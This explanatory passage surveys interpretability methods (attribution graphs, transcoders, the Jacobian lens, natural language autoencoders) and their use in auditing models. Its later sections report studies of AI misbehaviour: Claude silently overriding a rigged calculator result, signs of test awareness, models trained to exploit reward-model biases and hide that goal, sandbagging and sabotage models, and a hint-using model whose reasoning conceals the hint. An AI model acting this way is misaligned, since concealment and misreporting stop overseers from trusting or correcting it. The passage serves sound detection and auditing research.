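Between the features for the numbers and those for the sum are features that act like entries in an addition table, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. Before the threshold, a feature's value is a part that depends on the first number, plus a part that depends on the second, plus a constant. It follows that

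value(1, 4) + value(2, 3) = value(1, 3) + value(2, 4).

A feature for sums of 5 would need both values on the left to be above its threshold. But then at least one value on the right would be above it too, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but Claude answered 91. The experiments confirm that the two paths are largely separate, but not every detail of how the paths work.

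The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year, which is the volume number plus 1959, or 1995. Replacing the entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

### Declining to answer about unknown names

When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no definitive record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user talks to the assistant. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. An ordinary attribution graph would not show this suppression because it includes only active features, so the researchers compared the Batkin prompt with one about Michael Jordan.

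Turning on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport. The same mechanism may cause some of Claude's real mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, perhaps because the name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

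Turning on the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to make Claude decline, and most interventions worked only when they were much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers take these results as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing the attention weights simplifies the graph, but it removes the explanation whenever the answer depends on which tokens the model attends to. For example, when Claude answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that the answer came from the token "B", but not why Claude had attended to that option.

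Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying the two activations with a fixed matrix M between them. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is mainly a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_i · M d_j)

Here f_i and g_j are the strengths of the features at the two positions, and d_i and d_j are their directions. In the multiple-choice question, the important heads had high scores for tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and changing the strength of this feature on the options changed Claude's answer. Error terms hid the earlier steps, so it remained unclear how the model had determined that 1945 was correct.

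Using this method, Kamath and colleagues found two sets of attention heads that help Claude answer whether a banana is yellow. One responds when two properties fit together, and the other when they don't. Unexpectedly, they found no clear evidence that Claude first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with "yellow". When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

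The researchers used sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders to make attention tractable. With this change, the influences that pass through neurons are no longer linear, so this graph may describe the neurons less reliably than the original kind of graph does.

### Counting the characters in a line

Emails and source code often have lines of limited width, and a language model learns to predict where they break, even though its input contains tokens but no character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. In one prompt, lines could have up to 50 characters and the current one had 42. The likely next word, "aluminum", would have added ten characters, including its space and full stop, so Claude predicted a line break.

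The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. A linear probe could still read the current count from the activations with an R² of 0.985. Ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve. One, for example, is active for counts of about 35 to 55.

The curve allows an attention head to compare the count with the width of the line. A circle shows how. Place a count i at the angle iθ and a width k at the angle kθ, with θ small enough for everything to fit within one turn. The head can rotate the count by e steps and multiply the two vectors:

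(cos (i+e)θ, sin (i+e)θ) · (cos kθ, sin kθ) = cos((k − i − e)θ)

The result is largest when k − i = e, so the head responds most strongly when e characters remain. If the count and the width were single numbers, their product would keep growing as the line got longer instead of peaking. Claude has several such heads with different values of e, and together they give a good estimate of the remaining space. Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the next word.

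Removing the six dimensions from an early layer substantially increased the loss only where the next token was a line break. Changing the count in these dimensions changed whether Claude broke the line. The researchers also created something like an optical illusion by inserting the characters "@@" into the prompt about aluminum. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. The insertion diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

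Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to understand the task with only probes and patching, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They found those quantities through the features, but in many small pieces that they had to assemble by hand into a curve. They call this extra work a "complexity tax" on explanations made of features.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for the same geometry in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, using four ordered quantities, including indentation and bracket nesting depth. They found similar curves when the model could compute the quantity locally from the tokens, but not when it had to combine information from many positions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

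### Graphs for other models

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* released software that builds attribution graphs for models with public weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses this software to study planning. It keeps at most the 7,500 most influential features in each graph because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to interpret Gemma-2-2B's graphs for 100 prompts about capitals, where a state or country should appear as the middle step.

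*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process both images and text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to models that generate images by gradually removing noise. Each DifFRACT graph explains one feature at one position and one step of the process, which is only a small part of how the model generates an image.

Some studies use transcoders to find out what further training changed in a model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this for models trained to reason at length and traces the source of their hesitation. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma 3 model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. It was 98% accurate with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned a hint. They then ran transcoders made for the original model on the fine-tuned one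 to detect unusual activity.

Training transcoders takes a lot of compute, and it isn't clear that they are always worth it. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave much better graphs than neurons did when all neurons below a threshold were set to zero. But Arora and colleagues built a complete tracing method from neurons, and *ADAG* (2026) added a way to group and describe the neurons in a graph automatically. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are really just neurons. It compares how much of the influence on the output passes through readable parts rather than error terms. With 10 to 100 parts active, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons on this measure, but TopK transcoders did not.

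The same study used neurons to trace expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model than those in most of these studies. Claude Haiku first filtered the candidate neurons, keeping only those that seemed to concern apology or distress. The resulting graph can therefore show that such neurons are involved, but not that they account for most of the behaviour.

### Where the graph and the model differ

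Even the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error terms make up the difference, but no one can interpret them, and the graph doesn't show where they come from. On unusual prompts, they can dominate the graph. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused, but nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This seriously limits the method's use for investigating attacks.

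A graph can also match the output perfectly and still be wrong about how the model would respond to a change. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the corrected copy and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. For pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature, so the graphs help researchers choose which experiments to run. These experiments are fairly coarse. Researchers usually change whole groups of features at once, and often choose the layer at which the change has the largest effect.

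Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can get the right output in the wrong way. His network computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random lists learned this method. When Olah made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 in the rest, the transcoder learned a feature for that list. This one feature produces all three 1s, which would otherwise take three active features, so the sparsity penalty is smaller.

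Suppose this feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds the result to each of the first three outputs. For (1, 1, 1) it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (0.9, 1, 1) it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but the network would give (0.9, 1, 1). An attribution graph for the repeated list would show each output depending on all three inputs, although in the network each depends on only one. Olah found that training the transcoder to match the network's derivatives as well as its outputs largely solved the problem in this example, but he presents the result as preliminary.

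Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps, because their early features can write directly to late layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network that computes a logical function in several steps. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour with a sum of one-step paths. In the Dallas example, this error would make the Texas step harder to see, so it is unlikely to have created that step. Claude's answer of "Sacramento" is separate evidence for the Texas step. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is less certain, since the transcoder could show such a shortcut even if the model always went through Texas.

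## Can a model's internal state be put into words?

Someone has to work out what the features in an attribution graph mean before the graph can explain anything. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that produce words directly. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, and a natural language autoencoder writes a few short paragraphs about the activation. Simply asking the model is less reliable. Claude, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it had added 36 and 59.

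### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A language model's last step normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. The logit lens applies this step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This works fairly well in late layers, because every layer adds to the same vector. In earlier layers the results are often meaningless, because the model may represent a concept along a different direction from the one that later produces the word.

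The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. Researchers train a linear map for each layer that turns the activation into a prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which sets out the Jacobian lens in full, reports that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer early and often misses unstated steps that the answer depends on.

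The Jacobian lens also uses one matrix per layer, but computes it from derivatives:

J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

readout = softmax(W · norm(J(l) h_l))

Here h_l(t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The derivative, a matrix called a Jacobian, describes how a small change in h_l(t) affects h_final(t′). Anthropic's researchers averaged it over many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. Softmax turns logits into probabilities, though researchers mostly read only the top-ranked words. If J(l) is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

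Averaging over 1,000 unrelated prompts should mostly remove the effects that a concept has only in particular contexts. For example, strengthening the concept of France might make "Paris" more likely in a question about capitals and "French" more likely in a question about languages. The general tendency to make the model output "France" at some point should remain.

Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why derivatives do better than the tuned lens. The tuned lens is a trained map, so it picks up whatever later layers usually compute from a concept. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger that computation. For example, suppose the concept "spider" always has a strength of 0 or 1, and a later neuron adds 1 to the logit of "eight" whenever the strength is above 0.5. A line fitted to these cases has a slope of 1, so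 the fitted map would read "eight" from an activation that contains only "spider". The derivative is 0 at both strengths, because a small change doesn't cross the threshold.

This lens improves on the logit lens mainly because it includes later positions. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well appear soon after. The lens is also quick to fit. Ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000, and Nanda reports fitting a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour.

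*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions in which small changes grow and stay coherent as they pass through the network. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that it mainly reflects a few concepts that the model might express soon. So the lens could miss a concept that has a different effect in every context, or that matters only much later.

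### A small part of the activation with a large effect

In one test, Anthropic's researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine" and then "seven" at successively later layers, before switching to the rest of the word in the last few layers. Readouts from the first third of the network are mostly noise, and those near the end resemble ordinary next-token predictions.

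Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough of them could produce almost any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of an activation is the closest such sum to it.

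To find out how much this part matters, they built vectors for concepts without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before Claude answered a request to talk about a concept, such as soccer, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, which is a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

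Next, they asked Claude to think of a sport, or of something in one of 13 other categories, and to name it in one word. Before it answered, they swapped either the J-space part of the chosen concept's vector or the remainder for the same part of another concept's vector, scaling every change to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. The 5% effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

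The J-lens vectors could be expected to have some advantage, since the researchers chose them for their effect on what the model says. More surprisingly, over 90% of a concept's representation contributes almost nothing to naming it. Anthropic's researchers compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think underlies conscious access, but take no position on subjective experience. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, concludes that the results do not show whether the model has subjective experience.

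### Steps the model does not write down

Besides showing what a model is about to say, the lens can pick out vectors that the model uses for steps it never mentions. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

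Swapping an intermediate concept such as "spider" took effect about 17% earlier than swapping an answer such as "8", which suggests that the first swap doesn't simply change the answer directly. If it worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", no reasoning step would be involved, and both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also identified the intermediate concepts with probes that didn't depend on the lens. The J-space part of a probe's direction held only 10% to 15% of its variance, but swapping it changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest of the direction changed the answer to 28%, and to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part of the concept at its normal value. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results, 21 and 42, and then the answer, 49, at successively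 later layers.

But the model also uses information that never passes through the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while it read the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

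The same was true of line lengths. When Claude only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping number vectors made no difference, but when it had to report the length, numbers appeared and the swap changed its answer. An empty readout therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information, or even that it isn't using it. The lens would have been little help in discovering the curve of character counts that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

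### Replications on other models

Neuronpedia's public tool *Jacobian Lens* offers the lens for Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen models, and it shows the same "spider" step in Qwen. Nanda's commentary on Anthropic's paper has the most detailed outside check of any of the commentaries. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia ran that check on Qwen 3.6 27B before the paper's release.

They count the core claims as replicated, but the results were mixed. Swaps changed the model's reports in the expected direction, though weakly, and the tests with several languages succeeded. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda thinks errors in the replication or the weaker model could be the cause. On questions that needed an intermediate fact, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping that fact.

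Nanda attributes this last result to the questions being too easy. The vector for "Paris" may be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities. If so, the model could answer a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne by combining a general representation of "French" with "capital", without identifying France as a separate step. Anthropic's comparison of depths is evidence against this for Claude, but the Qwen experiment couldn't rule it out.

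The lens can also show only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a reader has to notice that they belong together. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases. Nanda's team found that one of these, which means "what does it mean", appeared near the top of the list on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing the activations away from four such tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Other models may have similar concepts but no token that reveals them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to solve this problem by building directions from the text of longer phrases and comparing them with the activation.

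Even a correct list of concepts doesn't show how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about how many legs a spider has or from a story about eight spiders. Nanda also expects many false positives, and recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

### Asking another model about the activation

An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gives fuller answers. To train one, researchers need activations for which they already know the right answer. For example, they might tell a model to bring quantum mechanics into its next reply, record its activations during the conversation, and train the oracle to say what the assistant will talk about. Karvonen and others, who introduced the name, found that oracles do better if they first learn a more general task, such as recovering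 the text that came before the activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained several oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and found them hard to trust. Simple changes to the wording of a question raised or lowered their scores by up to 10%. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also pick up its answer from the question. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without finding that in the activation.

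### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns by compressing an activation and reconstructing it, but the compressed version is ordinary text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads z and produces an estimate R(z). The loss is

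L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

and researchers report the share of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

Unmodified copies of the model don't work, because the verbalizer has never had a middle-layer activation as input and produces nonsense when given one. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read short pieces of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this preparation alone, the reconstructions usually explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

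Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. The reconstructor can learn from the gradient of its error, but the verbalizer can't, because it produces text by choosing one token after another. For open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each receives a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖². If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructor trains simultaneously on the same descriptions. By the end of training, the evaluated autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

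The verbalizer takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens, by contrast, needs little more than a matrix multiplication.

### Editing a description to change the model

To check that the descriptions relate to what a model does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's description of Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference, suitably scaled, to Claude's activation at that point:

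h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, with Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

With a large enough α, Claude stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and its most common last words became "mouse" and "house". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

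The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit may have just promoted that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made Claude give odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector of the same kind. The descriptions therefore captured something that affected Claude's choice, although small changes to the prompt also affected it.

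### True themes and invented details

Descriptions also contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model compare the descriptions with the text that Claude had read. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description had the correct topic but included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that accuracy for Opus 4.6 was 64% for claims about the theme, 28% for claims about people or other named things, and 24% for claims about details.

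When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that recurred in several descriptions were more likely to be true. The reconstructor provides a weaker check. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training on Claude, even though false claims help the reconstruction less than true ones. In smaller models, the rate seems to rise during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Given a sentence about a singer's real name, one of their autoencoders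 produced three different wrong names. In the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

Given only one of these descriptions from a released autoencoder, a language model could pick the correct continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues' count of unsupported claims is also strict, because the text so far may not support a correct statement about what the model expects next.

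All these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can read. People mainly want to know about the model's unstated beliefs and intentions, and there is usually no text to check claims about these against. The verbalizer is also a full language model, so, like an overly flexible probe, it could infer something from the activation that the original model never inferred.

### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

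In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description identifies an activation. For example, if the verbalizer wrote "Prague" for every text about Vienna and "Vienna" for every text about Prague, the reconstructor would learn to swap the names back, and the error could be as small as with the correct names.

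Zhang and Turner came close to building such an autoencoder. For the initial training of one for Qwen2.5-7B, they had Claude write false statements instead of its best guesses. After reinforcement learning, this autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for one trained normally, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even for the normally trained one, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Both usually got the last token of the text right, which may account for much of their success. An autoencoder trained to describe only the end of the text explained 67% of the variance.

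Training does remove useless text. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every initial description, it disappeared within 100 training steps. Their model was small and their training data limited. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims, even though it explained only 61% of the variance. That comparison also shows that the reconstruction score is a poor guide to accuracy.

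Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a different problem, a hidden code in the wording. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing contradictions caused a larger drop, but these changes also remove information. The results are good evidence against a code that depends on exact words or their order. The test would not detect the swap of Prague and Vienna, because a French translation would preserve the false name.

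### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. If four activations of length 1, pointing left, right, up and down, are equally likely, any guess of length 1 by the reconstructor has an average squared error of 2. A description that correctly says "horizontal" leaves only left and right, but the average error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for a true and useful statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" helps by ruling out up. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims, but its reward still doesn't require claims to be true.

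Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims directly, using a language model as the judge. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it for longer made them vague. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges whether each claim is true of the activation, instead of giving the whole description a single score.

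Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't give when asked. They had Qwen3-8B guess the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the period of old books and the age of bloggers. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, and the verbalizer's description of the difference revealed the word for most models.

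The methods have done less well at predicting what a model would do in a different situation. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested whether descriptions showed that the hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements nor training beyond the first 100 steps helped. They also cite a study by Karvonen and others that tested predictions of whether changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, gave no better predictions than the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

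## What has been found that people did not already know?

Much of the evidence so far comes from cases in which researchers already knew the right answer, such as the capital of Texas or the discs on an Othello board, so they could tell whether a method had worked. But people mostly want explanations when they don't know the answer, so the strictest test of a method is whether it reveals something new that researchers can confirm in another way. Saliency maps passed this test when they suggested that networks were relying on the padding around photographs of aeroplanes and the letters on chest X-rays. Editing the images confirmed both findings.

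### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish, as Anthropic reported in the model's system card. In one conversation, the user wrote in English and mentioned vodka, and Claude replied in Russian. Two findings suggest that the word "vodka" did not cause the switch. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to put Claude's activations into words, the descriptions mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared. Claude also still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

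They then examined five conversations, in each of which Claude switched to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions named each language. The descriptions named the language Claude would switch to well before it did so, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. Claude seemed to have become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language, sometimes before the message contained any plausible clue.

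This suggested that someone might have translated foreign prompts in the training data into English and left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such examples could lower its loss by guessing the original language from faint traces of it in the translation. The researchers later found training examples that matched this description.

The confirmation is strong because anyone can read the faulty examples without relying on the autoencoder. Researchers would have to retrain the model without these examples to prove that they caused the switches. A simpler method might also have found the fault. Seeing the model answer an English question in Russian might lead anyone to suspect training examples with the same mismatch, and software that identifies languages could search for them.

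Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also studied why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. Deception appeared in them only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph confirmed that Claude had computed the answer in advance and attended to it more strongly than to the tool's result, but did not settle whether Claude meant to deceive.

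Some findings cannot be checked against a model's visible behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations. To check this measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude towards or away from the idea of a test, and the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

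These checks give more support to the comparisons between tests than to the percentages themselves. The researchers described 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description mentioned a test. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would be counted as showing awareness from these errors alone.

### Looking for a hidden goal

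Researchers can also plant a fault in a model and challenge others to find it, as Marks and others at Anthropic did in 2025 with a blind auditing game. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to give answers that reward models score highly, even where the scores were mistaken. Reward models score answers during training in place of people.

The model's training began with invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases said to be shared by all reward models. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Noticing a habit such as adding chocolate was not enough, because the investigators had to find the goal behind the habits.

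Three of four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The winning teams had the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts, among other tools. The fourth team could only talk to the model. Because the winners could also find the invented study by searching the data, the game shows that more access helps, but not how much of the help came from looking inside the model.

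In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built and released a similar model based on Llama 3.3 70B. The model also acted on biases that they had left out of the later training, which suggests that it had learned a general goal rather than a list of habits. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never revealed the goal, even when they had it write the user's side of a conversation.

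They then looked at an autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama. One feature was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended a film or gave a country's population, and when it read about the Oxford study. This links several strange habits to a common source. However, the researchers didn't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't already know what to look for. In the original model, it responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, so its usual meaning would have been a poor clue to these habits.

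### Automated auditors

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start each run without that knowledge. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the goal in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most important tools were interpretability and a search of the training data.

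These tools overlapped more than they seemed to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recall that the agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the altered model's own data, but not with one trained on data without the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search those documents.

In their own 2026 test, they trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder only on general text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. Without access to the training data, it found the goal in 12% to 15% of runs when it had the natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read in the natural language autoencoder's descriptions that this was a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder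 had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the auditor did not find one for the common cause.

The advantage is large, but the setting favoured the method. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions named individual biases but not the goal behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study, even though its later training text didn't include the study. This would be normal in a real audit, but it means the test can't show whether the method would detect a goal that no training document describes.

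Searching the data was also very effective. Agents that could search only the early training text found the invented study almost at once, and the descriptions did not help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the descriptions did help them.

Other blind games have had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the investigators could not reliably tell models that deliberately underperformed from harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders showed promise after the researchers had learned which models were which, but they warn that such results are not strong evidence of what would work in a blind test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic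 and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Those three models had not been trained to hide what they did.

### Would it be enough to question the model?

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they usually need fewer resources and work on models whose weights are secret. If black-box methods uncover the same things as studying activations, there is less reason to study activations.

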